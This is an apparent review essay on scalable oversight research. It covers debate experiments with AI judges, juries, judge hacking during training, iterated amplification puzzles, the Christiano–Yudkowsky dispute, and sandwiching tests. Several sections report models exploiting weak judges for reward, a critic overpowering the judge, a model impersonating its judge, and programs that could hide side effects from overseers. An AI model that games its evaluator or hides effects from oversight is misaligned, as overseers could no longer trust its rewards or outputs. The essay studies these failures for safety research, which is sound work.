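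They measured the judge by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. An F1 score combines how often a verdict is right when the judge gives it with what share of the cases that deserve it receive it. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". A judge that accepted every solution by Claude Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because its F1 score for "incorrect" would be zero.

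In June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added three pairings on mathematics. The table gives the macro-F1 of the judge for all eight, depending on what it could read:

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Solution and its defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
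| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
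| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Full debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on three of the five original pairings and showed no effect on the other two. One of the three gains, for the larger Qwen pair on code, shrank to 7 points when the judge got a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions while still rejecting about as many right ones. This is more useful for training than rejecting fewer right solutions, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

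A single critique did about as well as a full debate with rebuttals. On the pairings that benefited, the two formats led to the same verdict 94–99% of the time.

The solution-only column is the fairest baseline for training, because an AI judge that provides rewards normally sees only the solution. On mathematics, most of debate's benefit disappears against this baseline. The larger Qwen pair scored 0.641 with the solution alone, 0.535 when the judge also read the proposer's defence (consultancy), and 0.690 with full debate. About two thirds of debate's 15-point gain over consultancy therefore only made up for the drop caused by the defence. For gpt-oss, the judge did as well with the solution alone as with the whole debate.

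Elasky and colleagues give two conditions for debate to help:

- The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.
- The judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

Both conditions held on the three original pairings that improved and failed on the other two. To measure checking, Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked things out for itself. With a critic present, the successful judges did so in at least 91% of cases. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of cases under consultancy but only 16–31% with a critic. Because the two conditions always held or failed together across the five pairings, the data can't show whether either alone would be enough.

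It is also unclear how much checking the successful judges did. In the pairings that benefited, the judge's score ended within 3 points of the critic's own. In the June update, the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably make most of their mistakes on hard problems, which would explain part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is mostly rubber-stamping.

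This method works as long as the critic has no reason to mislead. A commenter on the update objected that it is a "scaffolded grader" rather than an adversarial debate, because the critic is allowed to agree. The objection matters for training because a critic rewarded for every rejection would have a reason to mislead, and a judge that copies the critic's verdicts would have little protection.

### People and models as judges

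In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published experiments in which 507 people and eight language models judged debates. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments that few laypeople know well, such as supersonic airliners. They assigned each of two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 one statement to defend in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges picked a statement before and after the debate.

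| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. With a lone consultant, people went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

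The improvement for people is real but less impressive than it looks. About half of the participants began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Replacing everyone's answer with a coin toss would have raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50%, so more than half of the gain could have come from making people doubt what they believed. However, confident people were right more often. When Carro and colleagues pooled all the people who had judged a debate on the same statement, 61.3% were right, compared with 75% of those who were at least 85% confident. Training could use only the confident verdicts, but that would discard nearly three quarters of the verdicts.

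The strongest models probably knew most of the facts already, so they had little to learn. Carro and colleagues therefore also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. Among judges with the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers had told these judges to answer from the assigned viewpoint but to change their minds if they heard good reasons, so the judges may have kept to that viewpoint partly because they were following instructions.

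People are too slow to judge the thousands of debates in a training run, so a model usually has to do it. The results suggest that a debate format that helps human judges won't necessarily help model judges.

### Juries

A group of judges might be harder to mislead than one. Voudouris and colleagues suggested on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could protect debate against judges' systematic errors, and Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury.

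Voting made people's verdicts more accurate. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts into majority votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% after them. Weighting votes by confidence gave 65.3%. Accuracy barely changed when people discussed the debate with each other, going from 63.0% right before the discussion to 62.2% after it.

Copies of one model gained little from voting. Voting among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 raised accuracy from 50.5% to 53.8%, which was not a significant change, and seven copies did no better. Making the three agree on a verdict lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The copies tended to switch to the majority's answer, and did so more often when they were right. In panels of three, copies switched 25.8% of the time when they alone had the right answer and 17.7% of the time when they alone had the wrong one.

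Discussion did help more varied panels. Panels of seven judges, drawn at random from five models, improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also played people with different demographic backgrounds, so the experiment can't show whether the mix of models or the personas made the difference.

Studies of AI judges outside debate have found similar limits. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate within a jury made up of copies of the same model. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models on one benchmark, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By a standard formula, n judges with error correlation ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Nine judges are therefore equivalent to about 1.05 independent judges at a correlation of 0.95, and about 1.4 at 0.7. Combining different model families did not make the errors independent.

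*SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-member juries from five small models, and the best jury beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a majority vote of five judges did not beat the best single judge. Extra jurors can reduce random variation in a reward, but a model in training could still exploit the errors the jurors share.

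### Training against a judge alone

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Haosen Wang, 2026) studies how much training exploits a judge when there is no opponent. Wang trained two very small Qwen models on school-level word problems. A judge model read each solution without seeing the correct answer, and its confidence that the solution was right served as the reward.

Wang tried 12 combinations of model and judge. Average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any of them, although the judge accepted more and more answers in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded acceptance rates. For example, a judge with 3 billion parameters went from accepting 57% of the smaller model's answers to accepting 91%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge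 was the problem for that model. The smaller model made no clear progress even with that reward.

Nearly all of these judges were at least as large as the models they judged. Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training, but Wang's results suggest that the judge's quality may matter more than its advantage over that model. Late in training, the best judge accepted about half of all wrong answers, and the others accepted at least three quarters. With 12 combinations, Wang could not separate the two explanations statistically.

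### Training with an opponent

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that a judge was right about 4 percentage points more often after the debaters had trained by debating copies of themselves about the QuALITY stories. Earlier attempts to train debaters had not produced a significant gain. Because these debaters had to defend the wrong answer half the time, the experiment could show that the judge made better decisions, but not that the debaters learned to give better answers.

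Wells and colleagues (2026) let the model propose its own answers to competition mathematics problems. According to Kenton and colleagues, the answers became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to exploit the judge and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect the problems were too easy. The model could solve most of them at the start, which may be why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens.

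Kenton and colleagues' own experiment, published by Google DeepMind in August 2026, used harder problems. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Each debate went as follows:

1. Alice solves a problem, with private reasoning that nobody else sees.
2. Bob, played by the same model, reads the solution and writes a critique of up to 50, 100 or 150 words.
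3. The judge reads both and decides eight times whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. If six of the eight favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

After training, only Alice's first response is kept. The method can therefore work even if Bob's critiques are unfair or false, as long as Alice learns to give correct answers.

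They compared this with two other ways of training Alice. In the baseline, described earlier in connection with proxies, the judge saw only her solution. In the other, a program rewarded correct answers directly, which gives a rough upper limit for any AI judge. The highest accuracies on new problems were:

| Training reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
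| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and the upper limit (2.1 of 4.7 points). The comparison uses three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but say this is overconfident because they calculated it as if several attempts at the same problem were independent.

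More importantly, accuracy with debate stayed near its peak instead of falling as it did in the baseline, and the judge's verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer. On a task without known answers, developers wouldn't know when to stop training, so a method that stays near its peak is more useful than one that reaches it only briefly.

Some of that stability may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, to keep the two players in balance, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so Alice had less opportunity to learn to exploit the judge in the same number of steps. A baseline trained equally slowly would show how much this matters. Slower learning alone seems less likely to explain the higher peak.

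### Weaker judges and stronger critics

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The baseline was exploited sooner than with the ordinary judge. Debate with one critique did better than the baseline, but worse than it had with the ordinary judge. Adding a rebuttal by Alice raised accuracy almost to the level of the ordinary judge with one critique, whereas a rebuttal made no difference with the ordinary judge.

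This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that one critique was nearly as good as a full debate, because their judges could often assess solutions without help. Rebuttals may matter mainly when the judge depends on the debaters, which is also when debate would be most useful.

The critic, Bob, was harder to control than the solver, Alice. When Kenton and colleagues did not limit the length of critiques, Bob won on almost every problem and Alice's accuracy collapsed. They think current models trained by debate will exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict them. But a 150-word limit may also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle mistake.

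In a separate test, they trained Bob, the critic, using the correct answers, and it learned to tell whether Alice was right. But it improved only slowly when its reward depended on the judge reaching the right verdict. A gap in ability between critic and judge, the first of Elasky and colleagues' conditions, is therefore not enough if the critic can't communicate what it has learned to the judge.

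Training also overcame a prompt that told Alice to give wrong answers. Her accuracy started much lower but eventually reached a similar peak, because correct solutions were the easier way to win. This was a mild form of bad intent, and a model that had learned to mislead in earlier training might be more persistent.

Exploiting the judge seems to generalise unusually well. Judge scores carried over from training problems to new ones better than correctness scores did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weakness in the judge can be exploited on almost any problem, while a mathematical skill helps with only some. If so, a modest number of problems where the judge can be exploited could affect a model's behaviour on many others.

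### Choosing the best of many attempts

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper substitute for training runs. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored every combination. Each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500.

The researchers then simulated training by favouring the solutions that scored best. Drawing n solutions from a pool of N and keeping the best one selects the solution ranked k from the bottom with probability

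(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and 10 draws, the selected solution has an 18% chance of being the best and a 65% chance of being in the top five. The same formula, with the ranking reversed, picks the critiques that hurt a solution most. Raising n for one player at a time shows what each player contributes.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the score but lowered accuracy. Adding a critique reversed the fall in accuracy. Adding rebuttals helped further on programming and grid puzzles but hurt performance on formal proofs in Lean. Selecting stronger critiques made no clear difference on any of the three tasks.

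Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the critic. Their preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, and they consider it essential to train Bob together with Alice. One possible reason for the difference is that selection works on each question separately. Unlike training, it can't produce a strategy that exploits the judge on every question, so an adapting critic may have less to correct. Arcadia Alignment's main results also come from only 28 questions, too few to rule out a small benefit from stronger critiques.

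### Debates that do split the question

None of these debates divided a question recursively. The judge read a complete answer and everything the debaters said about it, and rebuttals continued the argument about that answer instead of moving to a smaller claim. The experiments therefore show that criticism can help a judge with an answer short enough to read, but not whether debate could supervise work too long for the judge to read. The small effect of rebuttals is not evidence against deeper decomposition. Debates this short are also unlikely to run into obfuscated arguments, which have to be long enough to hide a mistake.

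In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct. Checking a small claim could not fully settle this, because a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right answer. A judge that found the flaw might then have to solve the problem itself. In recursive debate, the judge would instead rule on the disputed step.

They tried having Alice write her solution in short numbered steps, without an opponent, so the judge could check each one. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. They suspect the format distracted the model from the mathematics. The judge still gave one verdict on the whole solution, so this tested presentation more than decomposition.

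Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on recursive debates in *When Debate Fails*. They implemented prover–estimator debate for the QuALITY questions, first with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and later with 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions. A stronger model checked the last claim in each debate.

Neither the prover, which splits the claims, nor the estimator, which assigns probabilities to the parts, learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero. Guan and Hou conclude that ordinary training may be unable to find good play even when a game has the right incentives. They regard the failure as structural, not a matter of scale.

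The experiment is too small to support that. The main set-up ran for at most 100 rounds and updated the prover only every fifth round, so the prover got about 20 updates, and its behaviour barely differed from the starting model's. The trees were shallow, the judgments at the bottom were noisy, and Guan and Hou do not report whether the final answers improved.

The prover's subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support, and nothing in the training directly rewarded splitting a claim well. This is likely to matter for larger models as well. In one debate, the last subclaim had no direct connection with the one above it. Even a correct verdict on such a subclaim gives no evidence about the original answer.

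## What small algorithmic experiments show about complex goals

A short program wrote the subquestions in the 2018 puzzles, so they could not drift away from the original question the way Guan and Hou's subclaims did. The puzzles avoided several other difficulties in the same way. How much they show about complex goals depends on which of those difficulties matter.

### What puzzles can establish

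The puzzles showed that a model can learn steadily from labels that change as it learns. X's own answers went into its labels, and no external reward corrected them. The five working examples prove that such training doesn't have to go round in circles or collapse, but they don't show how often it would. Lee and colleagues' addition models, which also trained on their own labels, did collapse after a few rounds.

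The puzzles also showed that learning to split a task can take far fewer labels than learning to solve it, and Christiano and colleagues expect the same to hold for realistic tasks. An overseer can always ignore X and answer directly, so X's help shouldn't make the task harder. But if the overseer does ignore X, each label is a complete solution and the advantage disappears. This could happen with tasks people do by intuition. For example, most people recognise a friend's face at once but would struggle to write subquestions about the nose and chin that lead to the same answer.

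Failure on the puzzles would have been more informative than success. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a method able to handle complex goals passes the puzzle test 95% of the time, and a method that can't passes 80% of the time because the puzzles leave out most of what makes such goals hard. Someone who starts 50% confident that the method can handle complex goals should move to 54% after a pass and to 20% after a failure.

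A failure counts this heavily only if the training method caused it. In the 2018 supervised runs, the same kind of network learned the puzzles from true answers, so if amplification had failed, the network's size would not have been a good explanation. Guan and Hou's failed debates are weaker evidence because their models may have been too small or trained too briefly.

### The four simplifications from 2018

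Christiano and colleagues list four ways they made the experiments easier: a program split the tasks, the tasks had known answers, X learned by supervised learning, and the question distribution already covered the subquestions. The table compares the main later experiments on these points.

| Experiment | Who split the task | External reward in training | How the model learned | Where the subquestions came from |
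|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles (2018) | A hand-written program | No | Supervised learning | A distribution chosen in advance |
| Film reviews (2020) | People | No training | No training | People |
| Book summaries (2021) | A fixed program | No | Imitation, then rewards | Running the tree |
| Recursive agents (2026) | The model | Yes | Rewards | The model |
| Debates on mathematics (2026) | Nobody | No | Rewards | No subquestions |

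None of these experiments removes all four simplifications at once. This matters because one simplification can make up for the absence of another. For example, recursive agents can safely invent their own splits because the external reward discourages bad ones, and it's unclear what would discourage them without that reward.

The hand-coded decomposition left open whether people can split interesting real-world tasks and whether a model can learn the messy splits that people produce. Ought's experiments suggest that people can sometimes split such tasks, though clumsily. There is very little evidence on whether models can learn from these splits, apart from Ought's largely unsuccessful attempt with GPT-2. The recursive agents did learn to split tasks, but mostly from a score rather than from people, so their splits need not reflect anyone's idea of a good answer.

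The 2018 experiments were easy to run and evaluate because their tasks had known answers. Christiano and colleagues ultimately care about tasks for which neither a program nor a person can provide a training signal. Later experiments have moved only partly towards such tasks. Nobody has a program that scores a summary of a novel, but a person can judge one after twelve hours of reading. The debates on mathematics used problems with known answers and hid those answers from the judge. This is a sensible way to test a method, but the models had presumably been trained earlier on similar problems with known answers, which would not be possible for a task that nobody has ever been able to score.

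Later work differs most from the 2018 experiments in using rewards instead of supervised learning, as in the training of the book summariser, the recursive agents and the debaters. Christiano and colleagues expected this to be necessary in many important applications, where the amplified system would teach a reward function and X would then learn to maximise it. Training with rewards also introduces a problem that the puzzles couldn't show. A model that learns from rewards, unlike one that copies labels, benefits from influencing its judge, and Kenton and colleagues' model learned to impersonate its judge. The stability of the 2018 training is therefore weak evidence about training with rewards.

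The question distribution has to cover the subquestions, and it also affects how a model divides its limited capacity among different kinds of question. In a realistic setting, designers might start with a few questions they care about and would have to work out what else the model needs to practise. Recursive agents partly solve this problem by training on the subtasks their parent agents create. Zhang and colleagues found that this works less well when a new task has to be split in an unfamiliar way.

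### Two further simplifications

Each of the five puzzles also uses the same few kinds of question at every level. Permutation powering, sequential assignments and wildcard search use one kind each, shortest path uses two and union find uses three. Training X to compute σ^6 therefore develops almost exactly the skill required for σ^13. Summarising summaries and crafting ingredients for other ingredients share this convenient structure.

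A complex goal usually needs different skills at different levels. Someone planning a railway has to forecast passenger numbers and also decide how many extra passengers would justify demolishing a street. Practice at forecasting doesn't teach anyone to make that decision. Results on Zhang and colleagues' chained tasks suggest that combining skills is hard for current models too.

The other unlisted simplification is that X had no easier way to score well than to compute the right function. H was a program, so X's answers could not flatter or confuse it. The closest thing to a shortcut was predicting H's "?" answers, which the curriculum didn't count.

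In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Geoffrey Irving illustrates such a conflict with the game of Go. If a program trains only to beat an opponent of fixed strength, it soon learns moves that work against that opponent but would lose badly against a strong one. Irving, once a decent amateur player, says that people pick up the same bad habits from playing too many weak opponents. In the puzzles, the facts at the bottom of the tree were always right and H always combined them correctly, so X had no comparable weakness to exploit.

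### Choosing a transit system

Christiano and colleagues' most detailed example of a complex goal is choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A model could learn to imitate people's judgements of such designs, but those judgements may be far from the best possible. It could instead learn from how real transit systems turn out, but each new example would take ten years.

They sketch a decomposition instead, starting with usefulness, cost and risk. Comparing costs means asking about construction, maintenance, disruption and effects on the landscape. It also means weighing immediate costs against later ones, which raises questions about interest rates, the returns on other uses of the money and people's "intrinsic time preferences". The unfinished sketch contains 27 subquestions on three levels.

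The question about time preferences can decide which design is better. Suppose design A costs $300 million more to build than design B but $20 million a year less to run for 40 years. If people discount future money at 2% a year, those savings are worth about $547 million today, so A is cheaper overall. At 7% they are worth about $267 million, and B is cheaper. Two planners could therefore agree on every engineering estimate and still choose different designs. Algebra determined how to combine the subanswers in the puzzles, but combining them here requires a value judgement. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn such judgements while it learns the facts.

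They argue that this decomposition, too, only has to help a little. They also think copies of X should be easier to coordinate than people, because copies can work one after another on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, and they have no office politics or conflicting interests. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite these disadvantages.

The comparison with organisations is less reassuring than it looks, because members of a planning office usually know what the project is for, while a worker deep in a decomposition tree may not. Copies of one model can also have organisational problems even when their interests don't conflict. In Srinivasan and colleagues' coding teams, agents tended to leave faults in the whole program for others to deal with. However, those models had not been trained in such teams, whereas the copies in iterated amplification would be.

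A small improvement in one round also doesn't guarantee a large one over many rounds. If every round made X 10% better and distillation lost nothing, X would be twice as good after about seven rounds. But if the gain halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, X would never get more than about 21% better. The gains in the puzzles couldn't run out this way, because the rule for splitting σ^k works for every k.

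The time and compute the method needs also limit the argument. In 2018 Christiano wrote that an approach that made AI development even ten times slower would be "almost totally doomed". Distillation should let the finished model run with little compute, but only if a single call can do the work of the whole tree. If it can't, running ten copies for a 10% gain would not be worth the extra compute.

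It's also unclear what "better" means for a transit design. Christiano and colleagues point out that if there were an external measure of quality, nobody would need a person's decomposition, because an AI could search for whatever predicted that measure best. Where there is no such measure, they suggest using the decomposition to define the task. But if the decomposition defines the right answer, it helps by definition. The claim that it helps a little is informative only if people have some independent idea of a good answer, such as the one they would reach after thinking for much longer.

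### Whether anyone still understands the whole

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out objections to amplification in 2018, and Christiano replied point by point. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that powerful AI will be very hard to align.

Yudkowsky starts from the premise that a system can behave badly even if all its parts mean well, and he doubts that good intentions would survive splitting the task. He adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The room as a whole carries on a conversation in Chinese. If the room orders a meal, the person has no say in the choice, because they don't know the room is ordering anything. Yudkowsky thinks the workers in a large decomposition tree would be in the same position. Each would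 spend a day on a fragment, and their good intentions could affect only what they understood.

Christiano answered that he thinks systems go wrong because of particular pressures, such as a search for whatever wins approval. He wants to start with weak agents that do no such search, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing one, and repeat. He wasn't assuming that a system made of good agents would be good, and he agreed that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful search together, in which case the method would fail.

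The sepsis task described earlier fits Yudkowsky's worry better than Christiano's reply. The teams missed patients that a single agent would have caught, although nobody had trained the teams to compete for approval. The remedy that worked best included giving one agent responsibility for the whole program, which strict factored cognition doesn't allow.

Yudkowsky also described a task that he thought agents working on small pieces couldn't do. Many copies of an agent, run one after another, must invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that relies on calculus. Each copy starts out knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day and stops running when the day ends. Yudkowsky doubted that any intuitive picture, such as a second derivative as acceleration, would let someone without calculus use this method in a design. The agents might succeed by blindly operating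 a larger program that solved the problem, but then they couldn't tell whether the result served a good purpose.

Christiano suggested settling his dispute with Yudkowsky by experiment. He thought the dispute was about whether thinking can be decomposed, and he expected amplification to manage things that looked even harder to him. He hoped they could find simple tasks for which they would predict different results.

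The example has become less relevant as a limit on ability, because current language models can already do calculus and a tree of calls doesn't have to build it up from arithmetic. But the puzzles had a safeguard that is lost with these models, since X began untrained. A language model starts with knowledge and habits from earlier training, including habits its overseer may not know about. Even a perfect decomposition wouldn't necessarily remove those habits.

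Another of Yudkowsky's examples is closer to the source of the disagreement. Suppose a network chooses better Go moves the longer it runs, but only up to a limit. One could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, and then continue from there. This saves time but can't get past the limit. Without the results of real games, the system also can't detect that it has stopped improving. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a serious objection, because he expects that even people who each have little time will eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions we face.

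Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about this premise. Christiano thinks a long series of small contributions will reach good answers without anyone having to run a process they don't understand. Yudkowsky thinks that for hard enough problems, either the answers will be poor or the understanding will be in a process that nobody oversees. The puzzles can't settle the disagreement, because algebra guaranteed that the small steps would lead to the right answer, and H was a program, so it had no intentions that could be lost.

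### How exact the imitation has to be

Yudkowsky did see one large advantage in amplification. If an AI imitated people exactly, its output would contain only what people would have put there. Training on rewards doesn't guarantee this. For example, it's easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send phone signals.

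He doubted that anyone could imitate a person this exactly without already having an extremely powerful AI. Imitating someone perfectly can be harder than outperforming them. For example, it would be easier to build a program that beats a historical Go master than one that plays so much like the master that scholars couldn't tell their games apart. If the imitation only has to look right to a human examiner, it could contain anything that the examiner can't detect.

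Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible and said his approach didn't depend on it. He hoped to notice hidden side effects by using an overseer that was smarter than the model being trained and had some insight into the model's reasoning. He would also look for situations in which the model was likely to behave badly. He called both problems hard, and wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

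None of this could come up in the puzzles. H was a short program that was easy to imitate, and an answer such as "8", unlike a transit plan or a large program, is too short to contain hidden additions.

### Knowledge that does not fit into subquestions

Even workers who understand the goal may know things they can't put into subquestions. In 2018 Christiano offered prizes for objections to his approach. In *Prize for probable problems*, he awarded $5,000 to Wei Dai, mainly for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces. Corrigibility is, roughly, an AI's willingness to accept correction and keep people in control.

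Noticing manipulation illustrates the difficulty. Someone reading a whole conversation may sense that one side is pressuring the other. A worker who sees only two sentences and has to say which is clearer can't use that sense, because each sentence may be harmless by itself. The person who can sense the pressure may not be able to write down rules for the workers to follow, just as a good translator often knows that a phrase sounds wrong without being able to say why.

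Showing the workers more text would help, but it would also give a manipulative text more opportunity to influence them. Alternatively, X could supply the intuition in a single call, but it would have to learn that intuition from somewhere. If X learns it from existing text, that text determines what X learns about manipulation, and the overseer can check it only against rules that people can state.

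Christiano and colleagues note that X may learn to treat a problem as a whole, but this only partly answers the concern. However X learns to produce the labels, people still make them by combining small pieces. If the pieces leave out something important, training does not reward X for restoring it. Both Ought's judges and the book summariser had trouble with meaning spread thinly across a text, which is some evidence that this happens in practice. Those experiments used small trees and an old model, so the problem could be temporary.

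The contest didn't settle the question, and Christiano hadn't expected it to. He wrote that he wanted to understand the challenges better, and that the approach wouldn't become promising just because nobody could prove it was doomed.

### Positions in 2026

In August 2026, Yudkowsky and Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at ILIAD III, a conference on AI alignment. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), they started with how hard it is to align AI systems much more capable than people. Yudkowsky expects that current human institutions, or anything close to them, can't do it. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

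In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving says that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that scalable oversight would work on a superintelligent model. He has in mind a model with powerful but limited heuristics, whereas many of the theorems about debate assume unlimited computing power. He also expects that obfuscated arguments could affect any scalable oversight method, including amplification. Irving and Yudkowsky seem to agree that the current methods are unproven, but to disagree about whether people can find better ones in time.

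Irving also doubts that good behaviour will carry over from easy cases to hard ones. Around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind language model that answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. If good behaviour didn't carry over from facts to poems within one model, success with permutations is very weak evidence about value judgements. Irving acknowledges that better models may generalise better, but he doesn't think developers should count on it.

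He still sees a use for small experiments, as long as researchers design them around a specific obstacle they expect to meet later. His main example of an obstacle that experiments revealed is obfuscated arguments. Using stronger models isn't enough, because today's models can keep up an adversarial exchange for only a few turns before their accuracy drops sharply, while people can argue for hours.

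Christiano has become more cautious too. In 2018, he and his colleagues thought amplification was likely to succeed on complex real-world problems, but they left a convincing demonstration to future work. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

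## Experiments that would test the approach more rigorously

A more convincing test needs tasks for which the experimenters can find the right answers but the model's supervisors can't. Researchers have proposed several such tests and tried some of them. Most don't split tasks recursively but could be adapted to do so.

### Sandwiching

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed choosing a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group trains or supervises the model, and the more capable group checks the result. For example, people without medical training might try to get good medical advice from a language model, and doctors would judge the advice. The method is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the two groups' abilities.

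Cotra wants to keep the experts and any data they have produced out of training completely. Otherwise the developers could train on expert answers, which won't be possible once models outperform every expert. This rule is hard to follow with language models, because their pretraining data usually includes a lot of expert writing.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes sandwiching as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts adjust the model until they are convinced that it does the task well, and experts then check whether it does. In the outer loop, researchers improve the oversight method and run the inner loop again. The goal is a method that lets non-experts succeed at the first attempt, without needing the experts' verdict.

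In their own, simpler experiment, people answered multiple-choice questions with and without a chat assistant. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others were about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone (best method) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
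| Weighted vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone. But each task had only five participants, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each because that person, unaided, did better than the model. The participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which supervisors of a truly hard task never would.

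The participants' overconfidence is more worrying. On the exam questions where the vote gave the highest possible confidence, 99%, only 81% of the answers were right, so the non-experts would have stopped the inner loop too early.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) combined sandwiching with a decomposition tree. Its system splits a vague request for a website into small design decisions. The user chooses or ranks options for each decision, and the system revises the rest of the tree after every answer. It then writes a requirements document, which the experimenters score by the share of the user's hidden requirements that it meets.

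With GPT-5, the tree scored 0.670 on 37 test cases, compared with 0.503 for ordinary conversation and 0.481 for a coding tool that asked no questions. The paper's headline improvement of 54% comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 0.359 with ordinary conversation and 0.554 with the tree. But the coding tool scored 0.464 with that model, so the improvement over the better baseline was 19%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was under 4%. Another language model with the full list of requirements played the users, so each extra question could reveal more of the answer key.

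### The three projects from 2019

Evans and colleagues proposed three projects to extend the 2018 puzzle experiments. They wanted one model to learn many kinds of decomposition, whereas the 2018 experiments used a model trained from scratch for each puzzle.

Their mathematics project uses school problems that a program generates, including some with larger numbers than those in training. An ordinary transformer had solved 76% of problems within the training range and 50% of those beyond it. The project would test whether splitting the problems narrows that gap. For example, to find the derivative of f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³ at x = 1, where g(y) = y − 2, a model could answer three subquestions:

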